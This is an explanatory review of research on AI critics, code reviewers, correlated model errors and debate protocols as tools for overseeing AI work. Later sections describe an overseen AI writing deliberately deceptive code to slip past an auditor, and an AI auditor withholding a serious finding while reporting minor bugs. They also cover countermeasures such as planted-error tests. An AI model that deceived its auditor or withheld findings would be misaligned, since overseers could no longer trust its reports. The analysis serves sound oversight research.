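The two lower percentages in each column, calculated from the reported changes of mind, explain most of the difference. A single advocate corrected false beliefs about as often as a debate did, but it also talked people out of true beliefs at nearly the same rate. Adding an opponent prevented most of these mistakes. A gap as large as 44% versus 11% is unlikely to have arisen by chance, even in groups this small.

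The 16-point gain is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started well below 50% and finished at 57.6%, which is not clearly better than chance. The group started low partly because the researchers had deliberately included about as many people with false beliefs about the general topic as with true ones. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

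Debate doesn't always help either. Jain and colleagues showed one group of fact-checkers two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. This kept them from over-relying on the AI, but their accuracy didn't improve even when the AI's own verdict was right, perhaps because they ignored both arguments.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

The largest body of experience outside experiments comes from OpenAI, where an AI reviewer examines every proposed change to the company's internal code. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and that over 80% of reactions to the comments were positive.

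The reviewer also checks code written by AI. It commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a revision, compared with 53% for comments on human work. The rate may be lower because the reviewer raises more false alarms on AI code, or because people who hand a task to an AI look less closely at the comments. In a separate test on problems that people had already identified, the reviewer found a larger share of the problems in human code than of those in AI code.

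The choice to favour precision over recall came from watching how programmers behave. A tool that raises many false alarms can make people miss more real flaws. A developer quoted in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) described being flooded with false alarms until "you miss the real issues because you start ignoring the feedback". Trębacz and colleagues found that giving the AI reviewer access to the whole codebase, and letting it run the code, helped it catch more critical problems while raising fewer false alarms.

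But a cautious reviewer that rarely wastes people's time also leads them to trust code it hasn't commented on more than they should. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, and in her talk Trębacz said that some people at OpenAI had already begun to rely on the reviewer as their check. One programmer elsewhere, a respondent in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), likewise feared that reviewers would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

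OpenAI has seen fewer cases in which accepted code later needed a bug fix. That is encouraging, but every change goes through the reviewer, so there is no comparison group. The programmers, or the AI that writes much of their code, may have improved over the same period.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled experiment with less favourable results. Expert developers who received AI reviews found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones, and they didn't save time or feel more confident. The AI had redirected their attention, which may explain why the extra problems they found were minor.

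### Liking a critique and judging correctly

Many of the figures that people cite in favour of AI critique don't measure whether anyone judged correctly:

| Result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques on natural errors in 63% of comparisons | Preference |
| Raters preferred critiques by people with CriticGPT to those by unassisted people over 60% of the time | Preference |
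| Over 80% of reactions to OpenAI's code reviewer were positive | Liking |
| 52.7% of the code reviewer's comments led to a change | Acceptance |
| Labellers found 45% of hidden flaws with help, 27% without | Recall on known flaws |
| Non-experts answered 73% of questions correctly with research suggestions, 74% without | Accuracy |
| Fact-checkers with quotations scored 79% when the AI was right and 64% when it was wrong | Accuracy, split by whether the AI was right |

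The preference figures are more informative than ordinary popularity ratings because McAleese and colleagues told the raters about a known bug in each program, which gave them some basis for deciding which critique was better. Acceptance is also informative, since a programmer who changes the code has usually thought about the comment. But people can accept a wrong comment or ignore a right one. Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers, hired to evaluate the comments, found it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct.

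Confidence is the least trustworthy of these measures. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, confidence rose most among the people who heard a single advocate, the group whose accuracy didn't improve. Someone surveying those participants might well have concluded that the AI was helpful.

### When critiques add information and when they mislead

AI help improved judgment most clearly when people could check its claims against material they could see, such as the summarised text, a line of code or a quotation from a web page. A reproducer allows the same kind of check on a claimed software flaw. People were much more likely to make mistakes when the AI offered a conclusion with a persuasive explanation, and when they lacked the knowledge to find a counterargument. An AI critique of a surgical plan might therefore help a surgeon but mislead a hospital manager.

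People who read the same AI critique may be pulled towards one opinion. In a test described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a paper gave it scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four scores are weak evidence, but if the effect is real, a journal that showed every referee the same critique might get fewer independent judgments than it has referees. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less blindly on AI advice if they had to make a decision before seeing it.

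Carro and colleagues found some support for keeping participants' judgments separate. They put participants who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. In another condition, participants discussed the question after the debate. Their accuracy stayed at about 62% after the discussion, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

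Help that works for beginners may make more experienced people less accurate. Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment after their pool of fact-checkers had gained experience and unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the uncertain sentences, the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them significantly less accurate than when they worked alone.

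## Whether good error-finding justifies trust in AI overseers

The argument from caught flaws concludes that people can rely on AI to oversee work, including the work of other AI systems. Whether that is true depends heavily on the share of human-missed flaws that the AI finds. Neither individual catches nor confirmation rates show that share.

### The case for relying on AI

Jan Leike, lead author of the 2018 proposal for recursive reward modeling, has long argued for AI assistance on the grounds that checking a bug is easier than finding one. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he points out that people are already bad at finding bugs, which is why so much code has them, and that they would do even worse with an entire code base written by a language model.

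Leike and others first made this argument before the critic it required existed. The confirmed flaws in OpenBSD, curl and the cryptography preprint show that such critics exist now. An AI overseer also doesn't have to be reliable on its own. Trębacz and colleagues treat code review as one of several layers, alongside monitors that read an AI agent's reasoning before it acts and security checks that can block an action. On this view, human oversight with AI should be compared with human oversight alone, which is known to miss a lot.

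### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose human reviewers miss 20% of the flaws in a body of work and an AI auditor misses 40%. The AI is the worse reviewer, but it may still help a lot. If its errors are independent of the human reviewers' errors, it also misses 40% of the flaws they miss, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. In the worst case, the AI catches only flaws that the human reviewers also catch, and together they still miss 20%.

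One human-missed flaw found by AI rules out the worst case, but only just. Out of 1,000 flaws, people miss 200. If the AI finds one of those, 199 remain, or 19.9%. In general, if people miss a share *h* of the flaws and the AI finds a share *s* of those, together they miss

*h*(1 − *s*).

| Share of human-missed flaws the AI finds | Number found, out of 200 | Flaws missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20% |
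| 0.5% | 1 | 19.9% |
| 20% | 40 | 16% |
| 60% (independent errors) | 120 | 8% |
| 100% | 200 | 0% |

An AI that finds 600 of the 1,000 flaws could be in any of these rows, so its overall recall doesn't show which row applies. A long list of catches doesn't either, because nobody knows how many flaws people missed in total. Curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 could be most of what its reviewers had overlooked or a small part of it.

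The calculation also assumes that people look for flaws as carefully as they did before they had the AI. If relying on the AI made them miss 30% of the flaws instead of 20%, it would have to find a third of the flaws they missed to bring the share missed back down to 20%.

### How much people and AI miss together

The best measurement of this overlap on safety questions comes from Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They put 3,957 questions to people and to AI models. Some questions were about facts or fairness, and others asked whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. At least three people recruited online answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict. The results with Claude Sonnet as the AI were:

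| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The AI and the human raters were both wrong on 22% of the questions. Given how often each was wrong, that figure would have been 13% if their errors were independent and about 35% if they overlapped completely. The AI was right on 41% of the questions that people got wrong, so it had a lot to add, but much less than the 65% that independent errors would imply. The raters were not experts, and Shi and colleagues deliberately chose questions that AI models often get wrong, so the exact figures won't carry over to code review or proofs.

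Someone who always knew whether to believe the human or the AI would have been right 78% of the time, against 65.3% for the AI alone. Shi and colleagues tried to get some of this gain by using confidence scores to choose between the human and AI answers. They tested 260 set-ups, and the best rule in each did 0.3 percentage points worse, on average, than always using the better of the two sources.

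Finding software flaws differs from most oversight because a test case that triggers a bug can settle a disagreement about whether the bug is real, so people can combine the bugs that humans and AIs find. When nothing can settle a disagreement between a human and an AI, people learn only that one of them is wrong.

Expert reviewers of scientific papers overlap much less than the raters did. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same point only 3.4% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a human and an AI and 20.9% for two AIs. By this measure, replacing one human on a panel with an AI reduces diversity only slightly, but a second AI adds less than the first. The points that only AI reviewers raised were often valid but tended to be less important. Nguyen and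 colleagues similarly found that people concentrated on higher-level concerns while AI listed technical ones.

Reviewers who report different flaws may still miss the same ones, since some flaws are hard for everyone to find. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of breast screening, where the lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. It recommends that hospitals test radiologists and AI on the same cases instead of comparing their separate accuracy rates.

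### When one model checks another

An AI auditor may share the blind spots of an AI author. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested whether language models make similar mistakes.

Counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree a lot by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The measure therefore counts only agreement beyond chance:

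(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models in fact agreed on 91% of questions, the score would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, where 0 means independence and 1 means complete agreement. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. AI judges also favoured models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

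These were older models answering multiple-choice questions, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) later also found that more accurate models have more correlated errors. Two models from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Such overlap makes a vote among models much less informative than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges a panel of *k* is worth when the average correlation between two judges' errors is *φ*:

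*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

For nine leading models, the correlation *φ* was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together. The test used sentences that people often read differently and treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar but milder effect, with ten judges worth 3.5 independent ones.

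*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models against a firmer answer key. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

### Whether a different developer's model helps

One remedy is to have one company's model check another's. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models that solved problems in mathematics, logic and other subjects, then judged solutions written by themselves, by related models or by models from other families. Filtering out rejected solutions improved accuracy least when a model checked its own work and most when it checked another family's. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong solutions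 from themselves or related models.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found almost no benefit. They had 15 openly available models judge the same true and false statements, and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. If the two accept false statements at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both accept a false statement at the rate

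*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the value expected if the models' errors were independent, and the second is what their similar errors add. Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activations. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method that share rose slightly.

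By the formula, for the reviewers who miss 20% and 40% of flaws, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of flaws that both miss from about 15% to 13%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but improving the second reviewer so that it misses only 30% lowers that share slightly more. A clearly better auditor can therefore be preferable to a worse one, even if it is more similar to the first reviewer.

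The two studies measured different things. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the verifier read a solution that another model had written, so a preference for its own style of reasoning could mislead it. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, neither model had written the statements. Oversight of AI work is closer to Lu and colleagues' tests, so using another developer's model is a sensible precaution, although it doesn't justify treating the two models as independent.

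With three or more auditors, even a perfect record of how each pair overlaps can hide the danger. Suppose that four kinds of flaw are equally common, and compare two teams of three auditors:

| Kind of flaw | Who misses it in team 1 | Who misses it in team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | All three | Nobody |
| B | Only the first | The first and second |
| C | Only the second | The first and third |
| D | Only the third | The second and third |

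In both teams, each auditor misses half the flaws, and any two auditors both miss the same quarter, as expected if their errors were independent. Yet every auditor in team 1 misses that same quarter, while at least one auditor in team 2 catches each flaw. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found signs of team 1's pattern in 67 models. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about twice the rate that their pairwise overlaps predicted.

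### Reasons for optimism about shared blind spots

Some evidence suggests that leading models differ more than this. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7) as judges of whether AI agents had met a list of requirements. Their sets of errors overlapped by an average of only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding. But two independent judges who are each wrong on a fifth of the items would share only 11% of the errors that either made, so these figures don't show that the models' errors were independent.

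A better reply is that a checker can succeed where the author failed, even if both are the same model. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons. The checker can compare different attempts at the same task and investigate where they conflict. It can also concentrate on a single claim, look up a source that the author never consulted, and follow a checklist built from past failures. For example, a model may write a program assuming that a library function sorts its output, but it will discover the mistake if it runs the function while checking.

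This suggests that a checker's method may matter as much as which model it is. Running code or opening a cited paper brings in outside information that a misconception shared by both models cannot alter. A second model that only reads the work and gives an opinion is much more likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

### Work that might be written to deceive

The people who wrote OpenBSD's code and the cryptography preprint were not trying to get flaws past an AI auditor, but an AI system under oversight might be. An auditor's measured recall is an average over mistakes that honest authors made or testers planted. A dishonest author's flaws would not be a typical sample of these, so an auditor that finds 95% of honest errors could find a much smaller share of deliberate ones. Finding more flaws in old code and papers would not answer this objection, because those would also be honest mistakes.

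Some checks work regardless of the author's intentions. A reproducer crashes the program whether the flaw was accidental or deliberate, and a proof assistant rejects an invalid step no matter who wrote it. But someone has to find the flaw before anyone can write a reproducer for it.

Experiments with deliberate deception are a partial substitute for real cases. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, AI critiques helped readers find flaws that people had hidden in summaries to mislead them. However, the deceivers were people writing a few sentences, not a capable AI system producing a large program. In Shi and colleagues' tests, questions about deceptive AI behaviour were among those where people most often caught the AI judge's mistakes, which is a reason to keep people involved. But on one of the two deception datasets, people became 6.2 points less accurate when they chose from a list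 of up to three answers suggested by an AI. When the AI's top answer was wrong and a right one was on the list, only 11% of those who picked from the list chose the right one.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge the risk at OpenAI, where the same model writes and reviews code, and say the company tries to test whether the reviewer remains effective. Leike supports AI critics but is also cautious. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he says current alignment work is still "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. The researcher Evan Hubinger agrees that the crucial problem, overseeing systems smarter than people, is still to come.

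### Questions with no reproducer

Many of the most important questions in oversight can't be settled by a test. For example, nobody can safely find out whether a plan for a power grid is dangerous by carrying it out. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes three kinds of work by how people can evaluate them. The easiest to evaluate is work with a score that should go up. Ordinary empirical science is harder, but people have a good record of judging it. Conceptual work is evaluated mainly by people thinking about it, which the essay describes as a comparatively weak method.

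AI reviewers seem to have particular trouble with judgments of this sort. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of changes to the instruction files that coding agents follow in a project. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 valid concerns about 446 proposed changes. Three AI reviewers, given the same changes and the full project, each found between 1.3% and 3.9% of those concerns, and together they found only 6.9%. They commented on formatting far more than people did, and rarely noticed when an instruction was missing, untrue or unnecessary.

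These numbers are much worse than the recall figures for planted errors, but they measure only how often AI raises the same concerns as people, not how often it finds problems that people missed. Some of the human concerns may also have depended on unwritten knowledge of the project. Still, no test fails when an instruction is missing, so an auditor has to know what the project needs.

People may be better at judging plans than this objection assumes. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, unassisted people correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. With two kinds of AI help, they got only 81.2% and 84.9% right, although they were better at recognising safe plans. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the help caused the change. If it did, the trade-off was a bad one for oversight, since approving a dangerous plan usually does more harm than delaying a safe one.

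The objection is weaker when an AI points to a specific flaw in a plan. For example, people can confirm "Step 4 deletes the backup before step 5 tests the copy" by reading two lines. They can therefore use AI to reject some bad plans even if they can't use it to certify good ones. The essay's answer is to automate the empirical work first, where people can judge the results, and use what that work produces to help with the rest.

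### An auditor that withholds findings

An auditor could also find a flaw and not report it. A record of caught flaws is no evidence against this, because a withheld finding never enters the record. An auditor that reported 99 minor bugs but withheld a serious one would still have an excellent record.

Tests with planted errors can help. If an auditor fails to report 10% of serious flaws, a test with 30 planted ones has a 96% chance of exposing at least one omission (1 − 0.9³⁰). The test can't show whether the auditor missed a flaw or withheld it, but the difference often doesn't matter to someone deciding how much to rely on the auditor's silence. It does matter if the auditor withholds only a few findings of a particular kind, because a general test may not include any flaws of that kind.

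Another approach is to examine the auditor's internal activations as well as its answers. When Gorbett and colleagues did this with simple classifiers, pairs of models jointly accepted 9.1% of false statements, compared with 13.3% when the researchers used the models' answers. This suggests that activations can contain information missing from the answers. The models were not trying to hide anything, though, so the result doesn't show that the method would expose a model that was hiding something.

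A third approach is to give another AI system a reason to reveal what the first leaves out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in experiments where a lone human adviser was assigned to argue for one answer, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent wins by bringing up that evidence.

### Why a flaw is short to show and soundness is not

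An objector can refute the claim that 8,051 is prime by giving two numbers, 83 and 97, which anyone can multiply to check. The claim that 8,053 is prime is true, but no pair of numbers proves it. The simplest method is to divide 8,053 by each of the 24 primes up to 89 and confirm that none divides it evenly, since skipping even one would leave a possible factor unchecked.

Most claims of soundness have this form. "This program has no memory errors" is a statement about every input, and "this proof is valid" is a statement about every step. An auditor's successes are all of the first, easy kind, while an overseer who approves a piece of work needs the second. (Mathematicians do have shorter certificates that a number is prime, just as a formal proof can certify a program, but someone has to discover that such a shortcut exists.)

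Debate theory tries to reduce the long kind of check to the short kind. The author of a claim breaks it into smaller claims, an opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until a person can judge what remains. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with a large change to a program:

1. The reviewing AI claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
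2. The coding AI traces the function step by step to defend it.
3. The reviewer disputes one step, where the function calls a library.
4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use.

A person can now decide the dispute by looking up a version number, without understanding the rest of the change. If the code were sound, the coder could answer every such challenge, so in theory, when a good opponent fails to win, that is evidence that the code is sound. It is stronger evidence than an auditor's silence, but only if the opponent can find the flaw when there is one.

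### Arguments whose flaw neither side can locate

The original proof about debate assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the flaw. Real systems can't, as Beth Barnes pointed out in 2020. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but no known method on ordinary computers can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these ten claims is false, but neither knows which, so the honest one has to guess. If it picks a range with no factor, the dishonest debater isn't caught.

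A 2024 version of debate avoids the problem by requiring the author to write out the whole argument in a form people can check. That gives up most of the savings in effort, because in the programming example, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short exchange but changes what the opponent must do. The prover, Alice, breaks the claim into parts, and the estimator, Bob, estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how far off the estimate is. They repeat this with that part, and at the end a person's judgment of one small claim replaces Bob's estimate.

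In the example of the large number, assume for simplicity that only one range contains a factor. Bob can say that one of the ten claims is false and give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't tell which is false either, so she will probably choose a true one, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 10 points. If she repeats the trick, his next estimate is off by about one point. She therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that nobody can find. Bob doesn't have to locate the error as long as he reports his uncertainty honestly.

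Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win this game if she knows the answers to her smaller claims and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only limited doubt about the conclusion. They also prove that if Alice is dishonest, Bob can keep her reward low on average without using vastly more computing power than she does. This second guarantee doesn't require a stable argument, so when the method fails for lack of stability, it rejects a true claim instead of accepting a false one.

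Bob's extra work still grows quickly with the number of smaller claims at each step. The bound includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is that number. The factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only when Alice divides her argument into a few smaller claims at a time.

The first version of this proof defined stability incorrectly, and three of the paper's authors later found and fixed the mistake in the main theorem.

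### What stability rules out

Suppose Alice claims a drug works because most studies support it. If two thirds of the studies do, the majority would disappear only if a sixth of all the studies were wrong. In the proof, this argument has a stability value *ρ* of 4. If each study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most 4 × 5% = 20%.

If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one mistake among the 50 overturns the conclusion. Here *ρ* is 50, and the same 5% chance of error gives no useful limit. One invalid step can likewise ruin a long mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future methods could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

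*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the method and strengthens its guarantee. Bob may now object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he does, she loses. Otherwise he picks one of her smaller claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument.

If Alice falsely says that two thirds of the studies support the drug, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the studies she counts as support, so checking one of them at random would expose her at least a quarter of the time. If the dispute goes three levels deep, with the same odds at each, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance per debate of reaching a false claim that a person can judge. Over about 190 debates, he would have a 95% chance of reaching at least one. If each level has 99 studies or 99 smaller claims, checking everything would take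 99³, or nearly a million, judgments.

This guarantee covers each question separately, whereas the earlier one was an average over many questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. To oversee more delicate arguments, researchers would have to know something about *how* people judge, such as which kinds of question they answer consistently.

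### What the proofs assume about debaters and judges

These theorems describe the best strategies in a game, and training may not produce debaters that play them. Recchia and colleagues note that in experiments so far, stronger debaters have led to more accurate judgments. They warn that this may not hold on harder questions, where an AI system might know an answer from something like intuition but be unable to explain it. In that case, an honest debater would have no advantage over a dishonest one.

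The proofs also assume that the person's final judgment is correct. That is reasonable for looking up a version number, but less so for deciding whether a study was well designed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* includes human error in its guarantees, which depend on two rates that must be supplied for each application: how often a check lets a false claim through, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

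Repeating a judgment helps with occasional errors. If a judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of claim 10% of the time, at random, three separate judgments will all be wrong only once in a thousand times. But repetition doesn't help if the judge has a misconception and accepts that kind of claim every time, because every debate will end with the same mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such systematic human errors among the problems their method leaves open.
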